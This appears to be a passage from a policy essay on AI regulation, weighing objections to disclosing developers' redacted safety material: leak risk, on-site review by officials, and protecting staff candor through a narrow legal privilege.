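Leaks are a more serious objection. An office that collected every developer's most dangerous passages would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. In late 2020, hackers took documents about COVID-19 vaccines from EMA, and some later appeared online. Hattingh would have developers submit all their claimed redactions, which would create such a collection. Officials could instead read the most dangerous passages at the developer's offices, as Illinois allows for auditors, and keep only a record of their decision. The SEC takes a milder precaution. It returns or destroys the unredacted material after a review if the company asks and meets its conditions.

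The last objection is that employees will be less candid. A researcher who expects officials to read her notes, and perhaps publish them, may describe a failed test more vaguely or avoid running it. This is plausible, but developers could say the same about any outside scrutiny. Ezell and Bucknall include both limits on confidentiality and wider legal privileges in their policy options, and the two could work together if the privilege is narrow. Many American states, for example, stop patients' lawyers from using a hospital's internal discussion of a medical error so that doctors can speak frankly, but the patient's records remain available.

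An AI law could similarly protect staff opinions and early drafts from publication and private lawsuits, but not test results or changes to safety rules. The regulator would still need to see internal discussion when it suspected a false claim, since an email might be the only evidence of pretext. Ezell and Bucknall also list mandatory experiments, which the researcher would have to run.
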